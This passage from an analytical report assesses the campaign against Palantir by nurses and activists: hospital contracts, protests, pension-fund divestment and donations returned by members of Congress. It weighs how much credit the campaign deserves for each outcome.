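The union could reduce the risk by keeping its staffing demands separate, so that a nurse who supports ICE could still sign a petition for more nurses per shift. It has partly done this with HCA, where its April protest led with staffing. But the union still demanded that HCA drop Palantir, and a nurse who only wanted a better schedule might have preferred a demand for minimum staffing.

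### New York's public hospitals

The clearest American success on hospital contracts came in New York, five months before the nurses' national protests. NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest municipal health system, had paid Palantir nearly $4 million since 2023 to help it collect payment for care. The Intercept reported in February 2026 that the software scanned patients' notes for services the hospitals had provided but not billed for. Its report used contract documents that AFSC had obtained through a public records request.

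Local groups then demanded an end to the contract. They included Make the Road, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit, which had helped organise the July 2025 protest at Palantir's New York office. Residents testified against the contract before the City Council. In March, Mitchell Katz, the hospital system's chief executive, told the council that the system would not renew the contract when it expired in October, according to AFSC's *NYC Hospital CEO announces Palantir contract will not be renewed* (2026).

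The hospitals' own explanation was that the contract was due to expire in the fall, as their spokesperson, Adam Shrier, had told The Intercept in February. He defended the work, saying that collecting all the insurance money the hospitals were owed was "critical" as coverage shrank and insurers used more AI to deny claims. AFSC's announcement quotes no criticism of Palantir from Katz. The hospitals let the contract expire, so O'Brien's statement that Purge Palantir pushed them "to end" it makes the decision sound more abrupt than it was.

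Still, the expiring contract could have been renewed, and Shrier didn't rule that out in February. Katz announced the decision about a month after the contract became public, to a council that had been hearing complaints about it. The campaign probably influenced the decision, and it forced the hospitals to discuss the contract in public. Politics may also have played a part, because Zohran Mamdani, whom Karp had often criticised, had just become mayor, and the mayor has considerable influence over the hospital system. But the mayor's office didn't respond to The Intercept about the contract, and Katz may already have had a replacement for the software in mind.

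The nurses' union deserves little of the credit. Although The Intercept quoted Hannah Drummond, the union organiser from Asheville, AFSC's announcement names community groups but no nurses' organisation. AFSC's records request mattered more than any rally, because New Yorkers could not object to the contract until they knew about it.

### MaineHealth, HCA and contracts elsewhere

MaineHealth and HCA, the two hospital groups the nurses have pressed hardest, have not agreed to drop Palantir. MaineHealth rejected the demand in July, and neither group appears on AFSC's list of results, which runs to November 2026. The New York method would be harder to repeat with them because both are private organisations. Activists can't use a public records law to get their contracts, and no city council can summon their chief executives to explain a renewal.

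England's health service has gone further than any American hospital group the nurses have targeted. In November 2026, AFSC reports, the British government announced that its contract with Palantir would end in 2029 and that British companies could replace parts of the work. Hospitals will still have the software for several more years. AFSC credits the decision to years of organising by health workers, patients and civil society, and Jeff and Kay had already called the British health workers' campaign "bigger and stronger" than the American one. But the offer to British companies suggests the government also wanted to rely less on a foreign supplier.

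The nurses also wanted public bodies in general to cut ties with Palantir. In August 2026, Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, signed a procurement policy that bars companies that have committed a "public integrity violation" in the past five years. According to AFSC, the policy covers companies involved in mass deportation, and the mayor's team named Palantir as an example. The nurses' rally that month is unlikely to have caused the policy, because they were protesting against a county pension fund, not the city's purchasing rules. Such a policy also normally takes longer to write than the few days between the rally and the end of August.

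For some results, AFSC lists activist pressure alongside other reasons. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million police contract, and AFSC attributes this partly to activists but notes that the official ground was a breach of procurement rules. Khan's spokesperson said Londoners would want public money to go to companies that shared the city's values, which suggests that the mayor had the protests in mind. Palantir has sued over the decision, and the court will be more concerned with the procurement rules than with the protests.

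### The San Francisco march and the Tampa protest

The union held its next large protest on 30 September, during its California affiliate's annual convention. The nurses marched from the San Francisco Marriott Marquis down Market and Sansome streets to ICE's building, with a police escort and a truck carrying the sign "Palantir tracks, ICE attacks!" Gazetteer SF's reporter described "hundreds" of nurses, administrators and union organisers. Michelle Gutierrez Vo estimated 1,500, which would have been nearly everyone at the convention.

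Even the lower figure would make it one of the larger protests against Palantir in the United States. But the marchers were already in town and staying near the start of the route, so the union did not have to persuade them to travel. The turnout shows that active members were willing to march, but it does not show that nurses across California were ready to take a day off to protest against Palantir.

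Staffing concerned the marchers more than their destination suggested. Natasha Kaur, the Kaiser nurse, said she and her colleagues worried about AI taking nurses off shifts to cut costs. Gazetteer SF's account includes no response from Palantir, ICE or a hospital. AFSC lists no U.S. hospital contract that ended in the two months after the march.

The union narrowed its target to HCA for its protest in Tampa, Florida, on 2 December. It called on nurses from HCA hospitals around the country to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), published the day before, reports the nurses' claim that HCA aims to cut staff. HCA had rejected the same accusation when Wired raised it in October.

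Two days after the protest, Targeted News Service listed a new 13-page report by the union, *Programmed to Understaff*. Its subtitle accuses HCA of using Palantir's AI "to Power a Staffing Crisis". With the protest and the report, the union returned to staffing, the complaint it knows most directly. This also made it easier for a nurse with no opinion on Gaza, or even a favourable view of ICE, to join in.

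### Pension funds and other investors

The nurses in Chicago wanted the Cook County Pension Fund to sell all its Palantir shares. Fox 32 Chicago, citing the union, put the holding at $28 million. As of early December, no vote by the fund's board to sell was publicly known, and the fund doesn't appear in AFSC's list.

The protest Marajda invited the nurses to was aimed at a different body, the Illinois State Board of Investment, which manages $29 billion for state employees. The Palestinian Community Network has protested at the board's quarterly meetings for two years. Lamkin reports that the board let 20 people in on 28 September. They had hoped to confront the state treasurer, Michael Frerichs, but he did not attend. Activists planned to return for the next meeting on 8 December. Marajda told the nurses' rally that the board had tripled its investment in Palantir since 2025. If that refers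 to the value of the shares, some of the increase may have come from a higher share price rather than new purchases.

Other public funds have been just as reluctant to divest. Sludge's *These State Pension Funds Invest in Palantir* (2026) asked eight state funds how investing in Palantir fitted their policies on human rights and corporate governance. None said it was considering selling. Only New York State's fund said it was talking to the company, and it called divestment "a last resort".

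In New Jersey, CWA District 1, a union that represents public workers, wants the state to sell more than $138 million of Palantir stock. It argues that pension money is workers' deferred wages, so the state has no right to speculate with it. That is a good reason to give workers a say, but the fund also has reason to be cautious, because the same workers need their pensions paid. Campaigners put their case to the state's investment council, which took no action. News From The States reported that the council's chair, Deepak Raj, said it would "definitely think about" what they had said.

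Some investors have asked Palantir to change instead of selling their shares. New York City Comptroller Levine asked the board for an independent review and the publication of its findings in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, filed a shareholder proposal asking for a similar assessment, according to Sisters of Mercy, another order. A fund that sells its shares loses the right to make such requests, and the sale doesn't take money out of Palantir's accounts because another investor buys the shares.

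The Presbyterian Church (USA) had been in talks with Palantir and GE Aerospace since 2024. In June 2026 it voted unanimously to sell its holdings of about $2.5 million, having concluded that more talks would not change Palantir's position. Those two years of talks explain the timing better than outside protests do, though AFSC counts the decision as a victory for activists.

Cambridge's pension fund holds a similar amount, about $2.6 million. AFSC describes the October vote as a decision to divest from companies with "severe and consistent involvement" in genocide, starting with three it names. In The Harvard Crimson's narrower account, the council named five companies and dropped the reference to AFSC's shortlist. Edelson also says the measure urges the city's pension funds to divest, so a sale may still depend on the people who run them.

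European investors have made much larger sales, in which the nurses had no visible part. By April 2026 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, had sold a stake once worth €825 million. Its spokesperson said only that it weighs risk, cost, sustainability and responsibility. KBC, a Belgian asset manager, removed Palantir from its ethical funds after deciding that more than 5 per cent of the company's revenue came from military contracts. Activists may have drawn KBC's attention to Palantir, but it was applying a rule that could exclude any company with that much military revenue.

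### Members of Congress and Palantir's money

The campaign has had more success with political donations than with hospitals or American pension funds. Purge Palantir publishes a "Palantir Payroll" of members of Congress who have received money linked to the company, and asks voters to press them to give it up. AFSC lists 15 members who have returned money, given it away or refused more.

| Member of Congress | What they did | When |
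|---|---|---|
| Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, Illinois | Gave $29,300 to immigrant-rights groups | December 2025 |
| Rep. Pat Ryan, New York | Pledged to give away more than $93,000 | February 2026 |
| Rep. Jason Crow and Sen. John Hickenlooper, Colorado | Promised tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant-rights groups | February 2026 |
| Rep. Ro Khanna, California | Refused future donations from executives | February 2026 |
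| Rep. Mike Levin, California | Refunded a contribution and refused more from Palantir | March 2026 |
| Rep. Seth Moulton, Massachusetts | Returned a donation from the employees' political committee | April 2026 |
| Rep. Ritchie Torres, New York | Gave Karp's contributions to charity and refused more from executives | May 2026 |
| Rep. Greg Stanton, Arizona | Gave $500 to a Latino justice organisation | May 2026 |
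| Rep. Veronica Escobar, Texas | Promised to give an executive's donation away | May 2026 |
| Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, Virginia | Promised past donations to groups that help immigrants, with no plan to take more | May 2026 |
| Sen. Chris Coons, Delaware | Refused money from Palantir, its political committee and top executives | July 2026 |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego, Arizona | Gave $17,500 to a fund for undocumented workers and refused more | July 2026 |
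| Rep. Sara Jacobs, California | Gave executives' money to a local workers' rights group | September 2026 |
| Sen. Martin Heinrich, New Mexico | Refused money from Palantir and its leaders | September 2026 |

AFSC's list wrongly gives the title of representative to Hickenlooper, who is a U.S. senator, and to Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who returned $4,750. The exact sums it gives for members of Congress total about $140,000, two-thirds of it from Ryan.

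"Palantir money" can come from individual employees or from a political action committee, a fund that collects their donations, because American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress. The Jersey Vindicator found that the campaign's database did not show who had given, when, or whether the money came from an employee or the committee. Much of what New Jersey's politicians had received came from one man, Mehdi Alhassani. A politician on the list may therefore have accepted a donation from one employee without having any dealings with the company.

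There is fairly good evidence that the campaign caused these decisions. Escobar said she had been unaware of the donation and was "grateful" that someone had brought it to her attention. Jacobs told AFSC directly what she had done with her donation, and Heinrich's spokespeople made his promise after local activists had pressed him for months.

The killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January also made the requests harder to refuse. An activist told El Observador that the deaths had galvanised networks like hers (*Bay Area Protestors Join Criticism of Palantir Over ICE Contract*, 2026). Four members of Congress gave up or refused Palantir money in February, and Moulton's spokesperson mentioned Minnesota when explaining his decision in April. Krishnamoorthi had acted in December, before either death, so the campaign was already having some effect.

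The nurses' part in this is harder to trace. In July National Nurses United urged Senator Dick Durbin to follow the example of Krishnamoorthi, Khanna, Crow, Ryan and Hickenlooper. All five had acted by the end of February, before the union held its first protest about donations, outside Senator Susan Collins's office on 12 March. The nurses may have helped persuade some of those who acted later, but AFSC doesn't credit them with any particular decision.

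The nurses went to the offices or homes of two senators, Collins and Durbin, neither of whom appears on AFSC's list. Durbin was not seeking re-election, so he had less to fear from angry voters. Collins was, but the union was backing a candidate for her seat, and returning the money would have given the union a success during the campaign.
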